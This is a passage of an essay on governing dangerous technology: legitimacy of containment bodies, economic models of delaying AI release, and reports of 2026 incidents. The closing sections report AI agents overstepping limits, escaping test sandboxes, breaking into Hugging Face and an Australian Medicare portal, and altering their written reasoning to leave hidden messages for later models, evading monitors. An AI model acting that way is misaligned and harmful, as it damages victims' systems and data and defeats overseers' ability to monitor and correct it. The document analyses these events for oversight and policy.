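The word "our" is a problem because the people who control a chokepoint will usually be the ones who put their values into practice. At present, the most important AI chokepoints are in the United States and a few friendly countries. Suleyman accepts that others will sometimes, "perhaps rightly", see measures against proliferation as American hegemony and Western arrogance.

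One way to answer "whose?" is to look for values that almost everyone shares. Nearly all governments and religions condemn mass murder, so a rule against releasing a deadly pathogen can be said to reflect humanity's values. People agree much less about whether parents should choose their children's genes, or whether an AI system should criticize the government. A contained world could let countries answer these questions differently, as long as their choices don't endanger one another. That would sometimes be difficult with AI, because the best model available everywhere may reflect one country's values.

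### The right to make the rules

An institution that contains a technology has to act before people agree about justice. Buchanan and Keohane therefore use a lower standard, legitimacy, which they define as the right to rule. They distinguish having this right from being believed to have it, since even a popular government may lack it. They think it would be self-defeating to withhold support from every institution that is less than fully just, because people need institutions to make progress toward justice.

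People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules even when they doubt a particular rule. This matters for containment because the head of a laboratory ordered to stop an experiment will often believe, sometimes correctly, that the experiment is safe. Such orders would achieve very little if everyone obeyed only the ones they agreed with.

Buchanan and Keohane propose three main tests:

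- The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and enough to live on.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. If a feasible and acceptable alternative would do much better, its legitimacy is in doubt.
- It must have integrity, meaning that what it does broadly matches its own rules and stated goals.

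Their example of poor integrity is the United Nations program that let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN officials did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures. A body that controlled dangerous AI could fail similarly if it quietly granted exceptions to its largest members.

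Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want it to publish the information people need to judge it, give public reasons for its most important decisions, and let critics challenge whose interests it serves. If it persistently withholds such information, they presume it is illegitimate.

The treaty body in the first world could meet all of these conditions. The superpower could meet some of them, but it would struggle to show that it had no acceptable alternative if a treaty would have worked as well. The secret agency fails because its method works only if nobody can ask for reasons.

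Even a good containment agency needs some secrets. For example, it can't publish instructions for making a pathogen to justify banning an experiment. But it could publish its legal standards, its budget and the number of orders it issues, and let judges from several countries examine the rest in private.

### Deciding by the people and for the people

Scharpf, who writes about democratic states and the European Union, divides legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, whose preferences should determine decisions, and output legitimacy comes from government for the people, which solves problems they cannot solve separately. For Scharpf, output legitimacy also includes limits on what governments may do, such as individual rights and independent courts, so a tyranny would not have it just by being effective.

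The two kinds of legitimacy mostly support each other within a well-run democracy, but they are harder to combine in a world agreement. If every country must consent, the agreement has high input legitimacy, but a single refusal can prevent any solution. Majority voting makes decisions easier, but Scharpf argues that it is legitimate only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which requires a sense of common identity. Danes who lose a Danish election can usually trust the winners to care about their welfare, but they have less reason to trust a world majority, since more than a third of the world's people live in India and China.

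Leaving decisions to each country doesn't solve the problem. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, although French voters had no control over the bank. Similarly, when the United States decides which models its companies may release, people in other countries bear part of the risk.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", which covers what happens between the voters' input and the results. It includes the process's efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. A well-run process can't make up for a ban that doesn't work, but throughput may be the most practical place to begin with global containment, because an agency can publish its reasons and hear complaints long before anyone creates a world parliament.

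Nielsen judges markets mainly by their output. He thinks a market is legitimate only insofar as it promotes the good, and that people may redesign it if it doesn't. This is reasonable for a market, which is a tool, but it would be a dangerous way to judge voters, because a government could claim that voters who chose badly had lost their right to choose.

### A minimum outcome and a fair procedure

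These arguments suggest that a good outcome can be only partly defined apart from the method. It must meet a minimum standard, however it is reached. That standard includes a very low risk of extinction and respect for the most basic human rights. A fair procedure should then choose among the outcomes that meet it.

This view resembles Rawls's idea of accepting whatever a fair system produces within a certain range. It explains why the unanimous gamble and the kind superpower both seem wrong. The gamble fails the minimum standard, and the superpower fails the fairness requirement. The view also lets countries make different choices about how much they want from a technology.

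No reasonable procedure could accept an annual extinction risk of one in ten, but exactly where to set the minimum does seem to depend on a procedure. If one country tolerates a risk of one in 10,000 and another insists on one in a million, they need a way to settle the disagreement. Buchanan and Keohane treat human rights similarly, starting with the least controversial ones and expecting institutions to meet higher standards as people come to understand more.

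The mixed view is harder to defend when no available outcome passes both tests. Suppose someone leaks the recipe for a pathogen that anyone could make and that would kill everybody. Governments have a week to stop it, and only the Panopticon can do so. They have built the equipment, but no parliament has authorized its use and there is no time to consult the public. Switching it on would violate basic rights and ignore fair procedure, but everyone would die if they left it off.

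The mixed view implies that neither outcome is right, but people still have to choose one. The best reason for putting survival first is that an oppressed society, unlike an extinct one, may one day recover its freedom. On this reasoning, the governments should switch the system on. They would still owe people an explanation, compensation for wrongful imprisonment, and an end to the surveillance as soon as it was safe.

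Buchanan and Keohane say that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might be legitimate even if it fails one or two of their tests. This requires that there is no feasible alternative, that doing without the institution would be sufficiently grim, and that there is reason to believe it has the resources and the will to correct its faults. Their example is an institution that lacks integrity but protects important human rights. An institution that violates such rights is a much harder case, and they do not say that it could qualify.

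Their last condition would be hard to meet, because emergency powers often outlast the emergency. For about three centuries, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, normally for no more than six months. Nearly all the dictators stepped down on time, but Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In 2001, the US Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

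The Roman example also shows how to make the choice less stark. Citizens can decide in calm times which emergencies would justify extreme measures, who could declare one, and how soon the measures must end. A government that followed those rules would still be oppressive for a while, but it would be using a power that the public had given it. Bostrom notes that unilateral action may be faster than negotiation, but that any state able to impose its will on the whole world would already amount to a weak form of global government. People who wanted to rely on a superpower's rule in an emergency would therefore have to accept the dangers of its dominance long before the emergency came.

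The case for oppressive means depends heavily on the claim that *only* they would work. The officials who make this claim are often the ones who would gain the power, and they may have good reasons for keeping some of the evidence secret. They may also have caused the emergency by neglecting vaccines, air filters or DNA order screening. A government that spent ten years ignoring such alternatives has a weaker excuse for oppression than one that tried them and failed, even if both now face the same choice.

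The hardest case is one where the danger never passes, which Bostrom says would happen if nobody could invent a defense and the dangerous knowledge survived. The surveillance could then never safely end, and the argument that an oppressed society may recover its freedom would be much weaker. Whether to accept such a system would depend on how oppressive it was and what would happen without it. If the alternative were extinction, even a harsh system might be worth accepting as long as people had some chance of improving it. A harsh system is much harder to justify if the alternative is a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because the survivors could rebuild, whereas nobody under a permanent tyranny would be free to do so.

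## How much benefit to give up for safety

A society that has agreed on a minimum standard of safety still has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety beyond it. The loss may include lives, because delaying a technology that cures diseases means some people die waiting for it. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate when the delay is worth it.

### The price of a year's delay

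Suppose people can release a technology now or a year from now. Let p be the chance that releasing it now causes a catastrophe, p′ the chance if they wait, L the loss in a catastrophe, and B the benefit they give up by waiting. Delay is worth it when

(p − p′) × L > B

Haste has the greatest benefit when a technology would end all deaths if it didn't kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If only people alive now count, and each life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points (60 million / 8.2 billion).

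This is slightly too strict, because releasing the technology now saves the 60 million only if the release goes well. If p is 10 per cent, the exact threshold is 0.66 points, and if p is 50 per cent, it is 0.37 points. The threshold also depends on how many deaths the technology would prevent. If it prevented only one in ten, a cut of about 0.07 points would be enough.

Counting future people lowers the threshold much further. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives. Delay would then be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, or about one in 22,000. If each future life counted for only a hundredth of a present one, the threshold would be 0.28 points. Nobody knows how long humanity would last, and philosophers disagree about whether preventing a birth is a loss.

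Delay is worthwhile only if it also makes the technology safer. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, the technology would end all deaths, and only people alive now count. The table shows how high today's risk must then be to justify waiting a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if today's risk is above |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 7 per cent |
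| 1 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 88 per cent |
| None | Waiting a year never helps |

Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. If the technology would remove a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, each year's delay has to cut the technology's own risk by roughly another 0.1 percentage points to avoid raising the total risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to increase it otherwise. This is a useful rough guide, but the case for waiting depends on how fast the AI risk falls, not how large it is. A short wait can be justified when the risk is small but falling quickly, and waiting is not justified if the risk never falls, however large it is.

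### When extra income stops being worth the risk

The economist Charles Jones measures the benefit mainly in income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6 today. Since g/δ is 10, people should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

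How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra income declines, which economists describe with a number, γ. When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

If γ is 1, v(c) rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher than today, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent.

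If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ has. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two.

In a second model, the AI carries a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt it. If U₀ is total well-being without AI and U₁ is total well-being if the AI works, people should accept any risk below

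1 − U₀ / U₁

| What the AI achieves | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth does not justify much risk when γ is 2, because well-being then has an upper limit. In Jones's model, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum. Longer lives justify far more risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

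Discounting the future less can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7 to 3 per cent, since more of the future is at stake. But if the AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The effective discount rate is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so a lasting benefit counts for 11 times as much in the world with AI.

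Jones points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them all these cutoffs are too high. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, but found a year later that a coding error had produced wrong results for pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

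### Going slowly in order to learn

People can also adopt a technology in some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give an example in which a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of eventually causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it will arrive after 20 years on average, so each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years, and to 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster happens, half of the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back.

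A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with it:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (d − α)N / (ρ − g₁)]

- O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g₀ and g₁ are their growth rates.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and d is the damage it does there after a disaster.
- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
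- ρ is the discount rate.

If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, full adoption of the new technology takes about 40 years when it grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slower at the higher growth rate because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage. A permanent loss growing at 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first-year size. At 3.8 per cent, it is 500 times.

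The slowdown affects only the dangerous sectors. According to the formula, the least dangerous sector in the example should switch after about 18 years with the slower-growing technology and after 9 years with the faster-growing one. The most dangerous sector should switch after about 43 years with the slower-growing technology and about 59 years with the faster-growing one.

These results depend on harm being hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and it would be best to adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it has clearly harmed learning. Their model suits this kind of damage much better than extinction, which would leave no sector to switch back.

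They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms only through use, some early use is worthwhile, preferably where mistakes are easy to undo.

Companies that pay for only part of the damage a technology causes will adopt it too soon. When a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. His conclusion is plausible for harms a company can afford, but not for those that would bankrupt it.

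### Whether faster growth is safer

Neither Jones nor Acemoglu and Lensman include any risk of catastrophe for a society that does without the new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. They argue that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high, so a society growing more slowly than that gives up income without becoming safer.

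Faster growth can reduce risk by bringing protective inventions sooner, so people spend less time exposed to dangers they cannot yet defend against. But speed doesn't help if the danger comes from making inventions, as in Bostrom's urn, where the total risk depends on how many inventions people draw, not how quickly they draw them. Faster research may even make each invention riskier by leaving less time for checks.

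The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a Kuznets curve. The pattern depends on the value of a year of life rising faster than consumption, which is also why the results from Jones's model favor caution. With γ at 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption.

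This assumes that governments turn the willingness to pay into good policy. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) accept that sufficiently bad policy or a large enough direct risk from acceleration could reverse their result. In the original version, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

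A reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises the more practical objection that fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend money on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. The Cold War supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer while building up their nuclear arsenals.

The argument is also about speeding up the whole economy, including work on defenses, so it does not show that anyone should speed up frontier AI in particular.

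### Delay for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He deliberately counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that success would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Releasing superintelligence now, instead of never, increases their life expectancy if

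(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any p below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful release. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, releasing immediately is best. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best choice changes as Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time.

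| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Add a 3 per cent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Add that life becomes twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Add that extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

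A simplification about death rates makes many of these delays too short. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people with decades left will die near the end of that time. With the actual death rate of 0.73 per cent, the formula gives almost 12 years for the first case in the table, instead of 8 months. Almost 12 years is somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even a rate of 1 per cent gives more than eight years.

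The risk remaining at release is also very high. In the last row, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, releasing at the best time still carries a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. Counting future generations would make taking such a risk much harder to justify. Bostrom leaves them for later work, but acknowledges that if they count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce existential risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage them to go ahead sooner.

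People alive today also have different interests. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who is old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier release than someone young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

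Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after developers have built a system capable enough to release, because they can then test that system. In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause then often lasts between a few months and a few years. Tests also let developers replace a fixed release date with a rule, such as releasing the system if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails.

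Bostrom summarizes the plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires developers to stop when competition is likely to be fiercest, and to keep the system confined while they test it. He accepts that nobody fully controls the timing. He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work into secret military programs.

### Expected value, precaution and a ceiling

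All four models use expected value, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Some people would instead follow a precautionary principle or set a maximum level of risk. Suppose a technology would prevent half of all deaths but has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, and this risk falls by a tenth each year.

If the aim is to maximize expected value and only people alive now count, it is best to release the technology now, because the first year's delay cuts the risk by 0.2 points, which is below the threshold of about 0.36. If the 1.3 trillion future people count as well, the best delay is about 42 years. That falls to about 6 years if the technology would also remove a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

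The main objection to this calculation is that a speculative number can determine the result. If humanity might have 10¹⁶ descendants, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would count for as much as preventing 10 million deaths today. Defenders reply that any decision about delay gives future people some weight, even if that weight is zero, and that a calculation makes it explicit. That is a good reason to do the calculation with several weights, but it doesn't show which weight is right.

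**Precaution.** The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Almost anyone who uses expected value could agree with this version. A stronger version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it, which in the example might mean waiting forever.

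Cass Sunstein, a law professor, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, since delay can also do serious harm. In the example, 30 million people a year would die waiting. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by restricting the principle to cases where some outcomes are unacceptable, nobody has reliable probabilities, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. This avoids the contradiction. The restricted principle might apply to a slightly faster search engine, but it does not apply to a technology that saves 30 million lives a year, because people care a great deal about that gain.

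Maximizing expected value can itself justify some precaution. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral but still delays adoption, because waiting provides information and some mistakes are permanent.

**A fixed ceiling.** Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. If a government applied the same figure to the extinction risk in the example, people would wait about 50 years for the technology. At 30 million deaths a year, about 1.5 billion people the technology could have saved would die in that time.

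The objection to a ceiling is that it ignores such benefits and that the number is arbitrary. Its defenders can reply that a company with billions of dollars at stake can always produce a higher estimate of the benefits, whereas a fixed limit is harder to argue away. People who disagree about acceptable risk could also choose the number by a fair procedure before they know which company it will affect. Even with a ceiling, someone would still have to measure the risk.

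A limit designed for factories may also be too loose for extinction, because a factory accident leaves survivors who can learn from it. The limit would have to cover the combined risk from the whole industry. If 20 developers each imposed an independent yearly risk of one in 10,000, the total risk would be about one in 500 a year, or 18 per cent over a century.

A ceiling on the risk from one technology can also increase the total risk. Suppose the technology in the example would remove the 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Waiting 50 years to meet the ceiling would then expose people to a 5 per cent chance of extinction from those causes in order to avoid a 2 per cent chance from the technology. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to apply to the combined risk of waiting for the technology and releasing it, but in this case every option would exceed one in 10,000.

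## How to tell whether containment is working

A ceiling on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a society's risk is below it. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't establish this, because it is compatible with a surprisingly large risk.

### What a quiet record can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly risk p was the same throughout, and each year was independent of the others, the chance of such a record was

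(1 − p)⁸¹

The chance of seeing no nuclear use over the whole record falls to 5 per cent when the yearly risk, p, is about 3.6 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years without nuclear use, gives 3.7 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above roughly 3.6 per cent. A risk at that level would leave about a 2.5 per cent chance of a century without nuclear use.

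The record is also consistent with a tiny risk, and it is weak evidence for choosing between moderate estimates. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely should now favor the lower figure by only about two to one. If the risk changed over time, the limit applies to the average, so this year's risk could be much higher.

Confirming that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without one. For AI, the four years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 rule out only a yearly risk above 53 per cent. The models of 2022 are also a poor guide to today's.

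The American space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights could not show who was right, because they were compatible with any risk up to about 12 per cent. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, which was close to the engineers' estimate. The engineers had known more than the managers about how the parts could fail.

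### Only survivors can count

The record is even harder to interpret when the risk is extinction. Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 3.6 per cent risk of extinction per year, and 1,000 safer ones each have a 0.01 per cent risk. After 81 years, people are still alive on about 50 of the dangerous planets and 992 of the safer ones, and none of the survivors has an extinction on record. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow".

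Philosophers disagree about how much evidence of safety a record of survival provides. On one view, it provides none, because anyone able to examine the record must have survived. On another, survivors who don't know which kind of planet they live on should think it is probably the safer kind, because 95 per cent of the planets with survivors are safer.

The dispute hardly matters for disasters that leave survivors, such as the use of a nuclear weapon. But it means that smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence about the risk of extinction than humanity's survival so far.

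### When success looks like needless caution

A precaution that works can look unnecessary, which people often call the prevention paradox. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. A comparison with countries that prepared much less is more informative. Italy and Russia were two of these, and they also had few problems, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although they benefited from software that others had repaired.

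Supporters of a useless measure can also use the paradox as an excuse, claiming credit when no disaster happens. To check such claims, people can estimate what would happen without the measure, then track something that comes before the harm. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and found that it would lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Scientists can test the chemistry behind that result and measure the gases in the air, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how an AI catastrophe would develop.

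### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence makes a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, habits and institutions have grown up around it.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) discusses two approaches, one of which is to keep rules flexible. For example, the European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. But flexibility helps only if regulators notice in time that the rules need changing.

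The other approach is to predict the effects early. Rahwan and his colleagues do this with experiments in which people respond to a technology that doesn't exist yet. From 2016 they published studies on whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, and one experiment collected more than 40 million decisions. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy cars that put passengers first. Lawmakers could learn of this conflict before fully driverless cars were on sale. Rahwan and his colleagues accept that people may misjudge how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. Because the method studies people, it also would not reveal what a new AI agent will do when a task turns out to be impossible.

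Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. That is good advice when there is a choice, but a competitor may choose a technology that is harder to correct because it is more profitable.

The dilemma also does not always hold. Several workers died making the additive for leaded petrol in 1923 and 1924, and doctors warned of a wider danger to public health at a conference in 1925. Drivers could still buy leaded petrol somewhere in the world until 2021. People had early warning, and control was still possible decades later, but governments did not act for most of that time.

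### Testing the ability to respond

People can test containment before a catastrophe by examining whether a society could deal with the start of one. The society would have to detect the problem, stop it before the harm became irreversible, reverse the damage and learn enough to prevent a repeat.

These abilities are much easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, because inspectors can stage harmless incidents as often as they like. If monitors catch all of 50 staged incidents, they probably miss fewer than 6 per cent of such incidents, by the same reasoning that applied to the nuclear record. Catching all of 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. The results apply to real incidents only if these resemble the staged ones, which is doubtful for AI models that can detect a test.

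Failing to handle a slow and fairly harmless incident is strong evidence that a society is unprepared for a worse one, though a society that passes every such test could still meet something too fast for it. Two real incidents involving OpenAI's agents occurred in 2026.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
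| OpenAI identified its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | Late September |

### Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

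After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI staff had seen the evidence in May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people in charge of the July response did not know its significance.

Hugging Face did much better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion with the help of AI, removed the intruder and told the police without knowing whose model was responsible. Safeguards against misuse on commercial AI models made the response harder. They blocked the company's attempts to analyze the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

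Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. From 13 to 19 July, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal network. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day OpenAI realized they were connected to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The damage was only partly reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, but nobody can take back copied data. According to Axios, the agents had downloaded four private collections of code.

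OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from this incident, and the next one may look different.

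The monitors also had gaps. In October METR published the results of a pilot review done earlier in the year. METR estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

Much of this monitoring depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not stay reliable. In the Financial Express article *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman backs AI safety debate*, Suleyman describes a case OpenAI disclosed in September where models had altered their written reasoning to leave messages for later versions.

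### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach did less damage but took far longer to discover. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, it sent an email to an address for public tips. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's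 AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. For four of those weeks, OpenAI knew about the flaw but the people who could repair it did not. The delay mattered even though the agent had finished its work, because anyone else could still have found the flaw.

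Nobody on the Australian side detected the agent, and nobody stopped it while it was in the portal. The main lesson so far is about reporting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI has promised to notify victims immediately and is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A law would be more reliable than the promise, and it could also specify whom companies must tell.

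### What the training pauses tested

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more safety evidence. It restarted that run two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Then, in September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause began on 20 September. What OpenAI learned in July did not prevent another escape, though this one did much less harm.

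During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their confined environments and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. These discoveries are better evidence that the pause was useful than the absence of a disaster during those 11 days is. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That is a low standard, since agents had spent days on difficult routes in July.

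The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

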